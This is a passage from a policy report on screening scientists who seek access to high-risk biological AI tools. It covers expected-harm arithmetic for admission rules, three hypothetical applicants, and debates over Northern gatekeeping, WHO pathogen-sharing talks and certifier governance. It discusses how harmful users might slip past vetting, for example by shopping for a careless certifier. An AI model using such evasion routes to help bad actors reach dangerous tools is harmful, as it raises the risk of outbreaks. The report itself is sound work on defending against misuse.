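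|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude Group 2 | 4,300 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Same documents | 2,700 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Substitutes allowed | 1,100 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Exclusion is the worst trade-off. Compared with the same-documents rule, it turns away another 1,600 genuine people to keep out 0.5 harmful people on average. That gain would vanish if two of the five found jobs in a Group 1 country, because the host would then expect to admit 2.1 harmful people, slightly more than under the same-documents rule.

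The choice between the other two rules is harder. Allowing substitutes admits 1,600 more genuine researchers than the same-documents rule, but also one more harmful person. If controls on what users can do inside the environment stop a third of harmful use, the number of harmful people who can do damage under the substitutes rule falls from 3.0 to 2.0, the same as under the same-documents rule with no controls.

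But a host that requires the same documents could use the same controls, and its figure would fall from 2.0 to 1.3. The same-documents rule would still admit fewer people who could do harm, but the gap would shrink from 1.0 to about 0.7. Controls can't close that gap unless they stop harmful use completely. The case for substitutes therefore depends on whether the 1,600 researchers are worth the extra risk.

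The same degree of confidence can be measured by how many times as likely a genuine applicant is to pass as a harmful one. In the example, this ratio is about 3.2 in Group 1 (95% against 30%) and about 2.7 in Group 2 with substitutes (80% against 30%), so the substitutes aren't quite as good as Group 1's documents. To match them, the host would have to tighten the substitutes until only about 25% of harmful applicants passed, which would lower the expected number of harmful people admitted from 3.0 to about 2.75. The documents work well for the people in Group 2 who have them, with a ratio of four, so a host shouldn't ignore a document just because a substitute exists.

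### What drives the result

The last column of the next table shows how many extra genuine researchers the host admits for each extra harmful person when it accepts substitutes. A higher number makes a stronger case for accepting substitutes.

| Change to the example | Harmful people admitted, same documents | Harmful people admitted, substitutes | Extra genuine researchers per extra harmful person |
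|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1,600 |
| One person in Group 2 intends harm | 1.6 | 1.8 | 8,000 |
| 25 people in Group 2 intend harm | 4.0 | 9.0 | 320 |
| Substitutes pass 15% of harmful applicants | 2.0 | 2.25 | 6,400 |
| Substitutes pass 50% of harmful applicants | 2.0 | 4.0 | 800 |
| Substitutes pass 60% of genuine applicants | 2.0 | 3.0 | 800 |
| Substitutes pass 95% of genuine applicants | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2,200 |

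The result depends heavily on how many people in Group 2 intend harm, and nobody knows that number. Going from one to 25 changes the last column 25-fold. The example uses a somewhat higher rate of harmful intent in Group 2 (one in about 800) than in Group 1 (one in about 1,200), without any evidence for the difference. With equal rates, accepting substitutes would admit about 2,400 genuine researchers for each extra harmful person.

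The host could estimate the share of harmful applicants who get through on substitutes for the ordinary documents by asking volunteers, with their employers' agreement, to send in false applications and counting how many succeed. It should test the ordinary documents the same way, since nobody has measured how well those work either.

Changes in Group 1 don't affect the last column, because both rules treat Group 1 alike. But an average of 1.5 harmful people from Group 1 pass under every rule, including the one that excludes Group 2. If the host checked Group 1 more closely and cut the pass rate of its harmful applicants from 30% to 10%, one fewer would pass on average, which would cancel the whole increase caused by the substitutes. One way to check more closely is to send applicant A's project to the same committee as B's, although closer checks would also refuse or delay some genuine people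 in Group 1.

### Costs the count leaves out

The count gives every refusal the same weight, but refusing a virologist in a country with an outbreak could do far more harm than refusing someone who has other tools. The virologist may have the only recent samples and be the only person who knows which patients they came from. If the host refuses, the work may not happen, or a laboratory abroad may do it weeks later.

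The count also leaves out people who never apply. Scientists in low- and middle-income countries had carried out only about 50 projects with UK Biobank's data in 12 years, according to Research Professional News' *Donor-funded scheme aims to redress geographic imbalance*. The biobank accepts applications from all over the world and had already cut its fee for those countries from £9,000 to £500, but some scientists still couldn't pay. A new fund, which held between $70,000 and $90,000 when it was reported, now covers the cost and could triple the number of projects. A host that looked only at its refusal rate might think it was treating everyone fairly even if few people from poorer countries applied.

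Accepting substitutes also takes staff time. In the example, 2,400 genuine applicants in Group 2 lack the documents. At two hours each, checking their other evidence would take 4,800 hours, or a little under three full-time posts. That is about three hours for each additional researcher admitted, which costs little compared with running the tool.

The largest omission is the harm a false admission could cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each harmful user who gets past the controls has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths per harmful user. If both rules include controls, accepting substitutes adds about 0.67 harmful users, or 67 expected deaths. The 1,600 extra researchers would offset this if they saved one life for every 24 of them, which seems achievable for people who work on vaccines and outbreaks.

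If the chance is 1 in 100 instead, the extra risk comes to about 6,700 expected deaths, and each researcher would have to save more than four lives on average. Some might, but probably most wouldn't. No one knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. Some people would also put extra weight on avoiding a catastrophe, because a country can't recover from a million deaths as it can from many small losses. For the same reason, they should put extra weight on the chance that a researcher stops a natural outbreak from becoming a catastrophe.

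For most tools, the benefit of accepting substitutes seems clearly greater than the risk, since a harmful user could do little with the tools. For high-risk tools, a host can still accept substitutes, but it should test how easy they are to fake. If a function is so dangerous that a host wouldn't trust evidence of this quality, it shouldn't trust ordinary documents either, because in the example those documents let through 30% of the harmful people in Group 1. It should restrict the function for everyone, for example by having its own staff run it.

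### Decisions on the three applicants

Suppose A, B and C all apply for the same high-risk tool, which predicts how mutations change a virus.

Applicant A wants to compare the tool's predictions with published data on influenza. A's passport matches, the university login confirms the job, and a funder confirms the grant that pays for it. The university's biosafety committee has never reviewed A's project, so the host sends the project to the shared committee. A moved to the United States a year ago, and a former colleague abroad vouches for A's work in the four years before that. The host approves A for one year but turns down A's request for a function that designs new proteins, because the project doesn't need it.

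Applicant B's vaccine project has already passed the shared committee, and the reviewer has cleared the sanctions match and spoken to someone outside B's government about the past five years. A video call and the director's confirmation establish B's identity and job, and a scientist in a regional laboratory network is the second source. The host approves B to use the same functions as A for one year.

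The committee lets B take out only a ranked list of existing mutations, which also addresses a remaining doubt that B's government could demand the results. B separately requested results that would help the laboratory build new variants, and the host refuses that request until the laboratory has written risk assessments. The reviewer records that the director's account and the shared committee's review took the place of a biosafety committee's letter.

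Applicant C wants to help vaccine companies choose which virus strains to target. C's identity, degree and personal history are clear, and the interview went well. The evidence about C's company is weaker. C has sent a business registration, a website and a letter from a colleague, but the company produced or filed all three. The reviewer finds one outside source, a hospital that paid the company for an analysis last year, but the standard for a high-risk tool requires two.

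The host gives C a medium-risk tool for a year, since one outside source is enough for that. C also gets 90 days of provisional access to the high-risk tool, limited to viruses with published results. In the decision letter, the host tells C that confirmation from an investor, a public funder or a second customer would settle the question, provided it comes directly to the host. The host can speak in confidence to a customer that doesn't want to be named publicly. C must also say who will receive the results. If nothing arrives within 90 days, C keeps the medium-risk tool and can apply again for the high-risk one.

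The reviewer records the reason as "one outside source for the company, two needed". A two-year-old company in Boston with the same evidence would get the same decision.

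## Who decides, and the charge of Northern gatekeeping

The host in the last section published its standard and applied it to everyone, but someone had to write that standard and choose the reviewers. If all those people work in North America and Europe, scientists elsewhere may see vetting as a way for rich countries to decide who gets to do advanced biology.

### The charge

Most of the proposals for vetting users of biological AI tools come from rich countries. Carter and Butchello wrote for a US non-profit, Feldman and colleagues took their precedents from US law, and OpenAI sets its own terms. The philanthropy Sentinel Bio paid for Carter and Butchello's framework and also supports CEPI's work on the biosecurity of its planned platform. None of this is evidence of bad faith, and CEPI has consulted experts from many countries, but a few people and funders have a lot of influence over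 who counts as a trustworthy scientist.

Critics say the criteria measure wealth more than trustworthiness. A survey of 1,122 researchers in low- and middle-income countries gives this some support. *Elsevier and Research4Life report finds researchers in low- and middle-income countries* (2026) reports that only 51% felt they had an equal opportunity to publish in international journals, and 54% said that finding ways to connect with partners was a major obstacle to collaboration. Elsevier, which sells journals, ran the survey, and it measures perceptions. Still, a host that asks for papers and foreign referees is asking for things many of these researchers say are hard to get.

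The last part of the charge is that the people shut out often supplied the samples and data. This complaint is loudest in WHO's talks on sharing pathogens. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, has called one draft "a mechanism of systematic exploitation of developing countries". AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *Legal Experts Warn Proposed Pandemic Deal Undermines Equity* says that countries shared COVID-19 samples and sequences within days, while people in the Global South waited months or years for tests, vaccines and treatments.

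These groups were writing about data and medicines, not AI tools. People who have raised similar worries about AI tools are more measured. They include some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed and participants at CEPI's Nairobi workshop. Masisi and colleagues point out that African laboratories depend on foreign technology companies whose compliance rules African governments don't control, and list "digital colonialism" among the issues that AI rules should address.

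Supplying samples gives a country a claim to share in the benefits, which could come as vaccines, but it is a weak argument for admitting a particular scientist because it doesn't show that the scientist is safe. Each country's contribution is also hard to determine. Only 16% of the sequences in the three main public databases record a country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

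Countries that supply pathogen samples have a strong argument for a say in who decides, because they can stop supplying them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine without Indonesia's permission. A delegate from a developing country made a similar threat in September 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the delegate as refusing any obligation to share pathogens while rich countries object to access contracts and early benefits. If countries withhold new samples, AI tools trained on pathogen data will get worse for everyone.

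### The case for strict admission

Supporters of strict vetting argue that if one country gives access to the wrong person, the resulting epidemic won't stay in that country. Poorer countries would probably suffer most, since they have fewer hospital beds and tend to get vaccines later. Campaigners cite the long wait for COVID-19 vaccines against rich countries, but it also gives poorer countries a reason to want dangerous users kept out.

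They can add that oversight does differ between countries. Masisi and colleagues describe national authorities with few inspectors, limited access to advanced genetic forensics and inadequate systems for auditing digital work. A host that accepted such an authority's assurance that a laboratory is safe might be relying on checks that never happened.

The strongest part of the case concerns certifiers, the bodies that approve researchers on a host's behalf. If the host accepts every certifier's approvals, someone who intends harm needs only one careless certifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 countries each have one certifier and one harmful applicant. Nineteen certifiers each have a 10% chance of approving their harmful applicant, and the last has a 90% chance.

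If everyone has to apply at home, the host can expect to admit 2.8 harmful people. That rises to about 6.6 if a quarter of the other 19 harmful applicants can move to the careless certifier, and to 18 if all of them can. Requiring people to apply where they work would therefore prevent much of the damage, but a determined person can find a job abroad or register a company there.

### What each side can answer

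Critics of gatekeeping can accept this account of the danger and still object to the remedy. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at a US Army laboratory, so credentials from a rich country don't guarantee that a researcher is trustworthy. The careless certifier in the example could just as well be a large American university that approves every request from its staff. Refusals also do more harm in poorer countries. Masisi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of researchers in most African countries have access to high-performance computing, so if a host refuses a researcher there, they may have no other way to run a large model.

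The best answer to the charge is that oversight costs money. A university that employs a safety officer is better able to notice a problem than one that can't afford one, so some criteria that correlate with wealth also give the host information it needs. The participants in Nairobi asked for fairer decisions about whom to trust, not for an end to the checks.

The danger of lax admission justifies a high standard, but it doesn't follow that rich countries should set and apply it. If the present criteria are unfair, that is a reason to share control and accept other evidence without lowering that standard. The two sides still disagree about whom to trust with the decision. Security officials may distrust reviewers from some countries, and scientists in those countries may distrust any system the officials control.

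### Export controls and Article X

Governments have had a version of this argument for decades under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Article III forbids countries from helping anyone make them. Article X gives countries the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's development.

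The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members agree on which pathogens and laboratory equipment need an export licence. Before one member approves an export that another has refused, it consults the member that refused. Argentina, India and Mexico belong to the group, but no African country does.

Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, have argued at treaty meetings that a self-selected club has no right to restrict trade that Article X protects. Australia Group members reply that their controls put Article III into practice and affect very little legitimate trade. Both sides have some support in the treaty's text, and no institution has the authority to settle the question. Some non-aligned countries have asked for a way to dispute export refusals. Export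 controls also divided the negotiators of a proposed inspection system for the treaty, and the United States rejected that proposal in 2001.

The group's members may be right that they refuse few exports, but they keep individual refusals confidential, so countries outside can't check. Outsiders would be equally unable to check a host that kept its refusal figures secret. India matched its export controls to the group's and joined in 2018, which suggests that such a group can admit new members. But India joined on terms that the existing members had written, which is what critics of gatekeeping object to.

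### GISAID's accounts and H3Africa's committee

GISAID began in 2008, soon after Indonesia's protest. Unlike the large public databases, it requires users to identify themselves and agree to credit the scientists who supplied the data. Because of these terms, many countries that were reluctant to put sequences in an open database were willing to put them in GISAID, and it received millions of coronavirus genomes during the COVID-19 pandemic.

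But it also gave GISAID power over each account, and some users complained that they had lost access without a clear explanation or a way to challenge the decision. In the best-known case, in March 2023, GISAID suspended the access of an international team that had analysed sequences Chinese scientists had collected at the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said the team had broken its terms, and the team denied it. Either way, GISAID both wrote the rules and decided whether someone had broken them. Whoever runs a secure environment would have the same power over people whose work depends on it.

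H3Africa, a programme of genetic research in Africa, separated some of these roles. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, funded the research until 2022, and a European archive stored much of the genetic data. Requests to use the data went to an access committee with African members, so the funders did not decide alone who could use it.

The parallel is imperfect because H3Africa's main concerns were privacy and the exploitation of African samples, so its committee did not need to look for people who might make weapons. A committee also needs money after the research grants end. But H3Africa shows that people from the region can take part in the decisions even when a foreign funder pays and the data is held on a foreign computer.

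### Registering users of pathogen data

In the WHO talks, developing countries are the ones asking for stricter checks on users. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) unfinished. The annex will set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences and receive the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries, with about three-quarters of the world's population, proposed standard contracts for anyone who receives the material. They also want users of the sequences to register.

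Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026) report in *User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS says developing countries* that the European Union, Norway, Japan and Switzerland were among those opposing user registration in July 2026, citing technical problems. Their article, written for Third World Network, relies heavily on unnamed delegates. They also report that the operators of the three main public databases, which let people download sequences anonymously, didn't want to police their users. Most of the databases at the talks suggested searching patents, publications and regulatory documents afterwards to find out who had used which sequences, but later agreed that this would be difficult. GISAID supported registration, and Pathoplexus, a newer database, was willing to help with or without it.

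*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), written for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the models that the Africa Group and the EU have proposed. Under the Africa Group's model, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data and give access through national and regional institutions. The EU's model would link existing databases under common rules and offer several kinds of access. Both would require users to accept binding terms, but they differ on whether people could get data without registering.

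The EU and other industrialised countries have argued that requiring full contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. Scientists in poorer countries could raise similar objections to vetting for AI tools. Each side seems to notice the burden of checks mainly when it would fall on its own researchers.

Developing countries want registration mainly to find out who profited from their data, but some of their supporters also make a security argument. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025) that a system can't prevent misuse if it can't track sequence data. Eleven legal experts say in a brief circulated by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation that anonymous access leaves biosecurity risks unaddressed.

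The link between access and benefits also has critics outside the rich countries' delegations. Love (2026) wrote *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge and medicines. He argues that restricting information hinders scientific collaboration and gives countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Governments could instead require companies to share benefits when they ask permission to sell a product.

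This makes sense for benefits but wouldn't work for security, because someone making a weapon wouldn't apply for permission to sell it. A host should therefore vet scientists without regard to whether their country receives a fair share of the vaccines.

Registration is also a much lighter check than vetting, because it records who took the data but doesn't assess whether they should have it. If the final annex requires registration, an AI host could ask for confirmation that an applicant is already a registered user, which would help someone like applicant B. If anonymous downloads continue, a skilled person could train a model on the same public sequences without ever applying to the host, though they would still lack any unpublished laboratory results.

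The ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text, although negotiators reported "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are planned for January, February and March. The target for the annex is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

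### One central office

The simplest arrangement is a single office that vets every applicant in the world. It could apply one standard, compare similar cases and learn from its mistakes, and nobody could shop around for a careless certifier. But any mistake or corruption in the office would affect everyone.

A few governments and foundations would probably have to pay for the office, because fees would keep out the poorest applicants. The office would then be vulnerable if one of these funders withdrew. The United States, WHO's largest funder for many years, left the organisation in January 2026. The government of the country where the office sits could also order it to hand over files or refuse applicants from a rival country.

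Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought international users might find it hard to take part in a platform run by a US national laboratory or another US government body. Interviewees from those laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff to run one. The best-equipped operators could therefore be among the least trusted abroad. The worry comes from a few experts, and nobody seems to have measured how many scientists would stay away. But it is reasonable, given that NIH has barred institutions in six countries from its databases.

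### National certifiers

Alternatively, each government could certify its own researchers and the host could accept the certificates. A national authority can search records closed to foreigners, and it may already know the laboratory. This would shift much of the work from the host to each country, and the countries with the fewest inspectors would have to build the most vetting capacity.

A weak authority might approve everyone who pays the fee. A hostile one could certify its government's weapons scientists and refuse the government's critics. B's certifier might be the health ministry that employs B, which becomes a problem if B disagrees with the minister.

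This arrangement wouldn't work smoothly for applicant A either. The US government checks people who handle dangerous pathogens, but it has no general scheme for certifying researchers who only want to run a model. Any system of national certificates would need to let researchers apply directly to the host if their government can't or won't certify them.

### Regional committees

Scientists and biosafety specialists from several neighbouring countries could review applications together. They would know the region's institutions and could read documents in its languages. African regulators already do something like this for vaccine trials through the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, which WHO set up in 2006. In the WHO talks, the Africa Group has proposed that manufacturers sign a data access agreement with a country or regional hub and a separate agreement on benefits with WHO, according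 to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

Finding reviewers may be easier than rich-country hosts expect. In the Elsevier survey, 75% of researchers said they would like to join a journal's editorial board, but only 37% had received an invitation in the past five years. A committee would still have to train people, because judging whether a project could be misused differs from reviewing a paper. It should also pay them, since relying on unpaid volunteers would favour those whose universities give them time for the work.

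Regional committees have their own politics. A powerful country could press its neighbours to approve its applicants or refuse another country's. In a small field, members may be an applicant's friends or competitors and would have to step aside. Some applicants, such as an Israeli or Taiwanese researcher, might reasonably trust a distant office more than a committee of nearby governments' nominees, so applicants should be able to ask for another region's committee.

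### Mutual recognition with audits

Under mutual recognition, several certifiers agree on a standard and accept one another's approvals, and auditors check that each certifier meets the standard. The certifiers could be national authorities, regional committees or groups of universities. Bodies that accredit testing laboratories already do this, so that one country can accept another's test results.

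Auditors can pick approved files at random and check whether the required evidence is there. If 10% of a certifier's approvals lack it, a random sample of 30 files has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 2% lack it, the chance falls to about 45%. These audits are good at finding careless certifiers but poor at finding hostile ones, whose files will be complete. To find those, auditors would also have to contact some of the referees and send in test applications.

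The certifiers would share the cost of audits, which would be hardest on small certifiers unless the host paid their share. Trust in the system would depend on who does the auditing. If Americans and Europeans audit everyone else, the charge of gatekeeping would then apply to the auditors. Mixed teams from different regions would be better, and they should audit large Northern universities as often as anyone else. Applicants elsewhere would have good reason to trust the system if a famous university lost its recognition for sloppy checks.

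| Arrangement | Who would probably pay | What a weak or hostile certifier could do | Would applicants trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | A few governments and foundations | Damage the whole system, or give in to the government where it sits | Depends on the location and the board |
| National certifiers | Each government | Approve its own weapons scientists, or refuse its critics | Only those who trust their own government |
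| Regional committees | Donors and regional bodies | Favour powerful neighbours or personal contacts | Probably most, if they can choose another region |
| Mutual recognition with audits | The host and the certifiers | Let in people whom others refused, until an audit finds it | Yes, if auditors also penalise Northern certifiers |

### A combination

A combination of arrangements could address both careless certification and distrust of the vetting office, which no single arrangement does. A central office could confirm identity, search the sanctions lists and keep the logs, because these tasks need consistency more than local knowledge. Regional committees could judge the institution and the project. For the most dangerous functions, a second committee from another region would have to agree.

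In the example with 20 certifiers, suppose all 20 harmful applicants go to the careless one, which approves 90% of them. If an independent second committee then approves 10% of those, the expected number admitted falls from 18 to 1.8. But if each committee approves 90% of honest applicants, only 81% pass both, so the host shouldn't require a second approval for ordinary tools.

Somebody still has to write the standard. One model is the Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Half the voting seats on its board belong to donors and half to the countries and organisations that carry out the work, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority in each half. If a secure environment's board worked like this, rich countries couldn't impose criteria on everyone else, and the other members couldn't lower the standard without the donors' agreement. Such a board could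 deadlock, as the WHO talks did, so it should agree in advance that the existing standard stays in force until both halves accept a new one.

This would be a lot to build for a facility that doesn't exist yet. Carter and Olsen say that CEPI is already working on governance for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, so CEPI is the obvious place to start. It could begin with one regional committee and compare the committee's decisions with its own staff's decisions on the same files.

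### Safeguards for applicants

Applicants need to know the rules and be able to challenge a decision, whoever makes it. Carter and Butchello want platforms to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". A host can publish which evidence it accepts without helping an attacker much, because knowing that an employer must be confirmed by two independent sources doesn't make a second source easier to fake. But it should keep secret the patterns its monitoring software looks for. It should give several months' notice before changing the criteria, unless security requires an urgent change.

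There needs to be a consequence when a host misses a deadline. A late case could go to a senior reviewer, and the host could publish the number of such cases. Automatic approval would be unsafe for a high-risk tool. Twenty working days might be reasonable for an ordinary application and three for an outbreak, with temporary supervised access if the identity check is complete.

Written reasons are most useful if someone other than the host can review them. An appeal panel should have members from several regions who took no part in the original decision, serve fixed terms and can't be dismissed by the host. It should be able to overturn a refusal or a suspension. It should also see any confidential evidence, such as a warning from a government, and give the applicant a summary that doesn't reveal the source. If a government won't let the panel see its evidence, the host should give the warning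 little weight. Otherwise, governments could block scientists without explaining why.

Applicant C's company, for example, had one outside source when it needed two. C might argue on appeal that an audited bank record of an investor's payment is independent of the company. If the panel agreed, the host would add such records to the published list, and the next start-up wouldn't have to appeal. The panel should publish its rulings without names, so that applicants in different regions can see whether it treats them alike.

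Appeals would take a modest amount of staff time. In the earlier example, the host refused about 1,100 people when it accepted substitutes. If a fifth of them appealed and two panel members each spent four hours on every case, the total would be about 1,760 hours, or roughly one full-time post.

Publishing refusal figures by country would let outsiders test the charge of gatekeeping, but small numbers can mislead. Suppose the host refuses 20% of applicants everywhere, and five people apply from one country. There is about a one in four chance that at least two of them will be refused, a rate of 40% or more. The host could combine several years or group small countries, which would also make individuals harder to identify. It should also count unfinished applications, because people who give up when they can't supply something the form requires don't appear as refusals. A higher refusal rate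 in one region doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason for the appeal panel to re-examine a sample of files.

The files need protection because they hold passports, work histories and the names of referees, and the logs show what scientists are working on before they publish. The host should delete copies of identity documents once it has checked them, and keep reviewers from seeing the work of direct competitors. A few of Carter and Butchello's participants suggested linking user monitoring to law enforcement where there is good reason. A host that does this should say in advance which authorities it would contact and on what evidence. Files held by an international organisation usually have some legal protection from national authorities, which a company or a national laboratory can't offer. This is another reason to put the central office under an international body.

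Finally, some institutions will need money to meet the standard. The host could pay for a biosafety course, an outside audit or a reliable mail server, and give institutions time to use the help before a new requirement takes effect. Without that help, the host would turn away the same laboratories as before, even if a representative board had written the requirement.

The money should be part of the host's core budget, because voluntary contributions may never arrive. Countries launched the Cali Fund in 2025 to collect payments from companies that profit from genetic data, and it was expected to raise about $1 billion a year. Asianet Newsable reports that it had received $10,588 by 10 November 2026.
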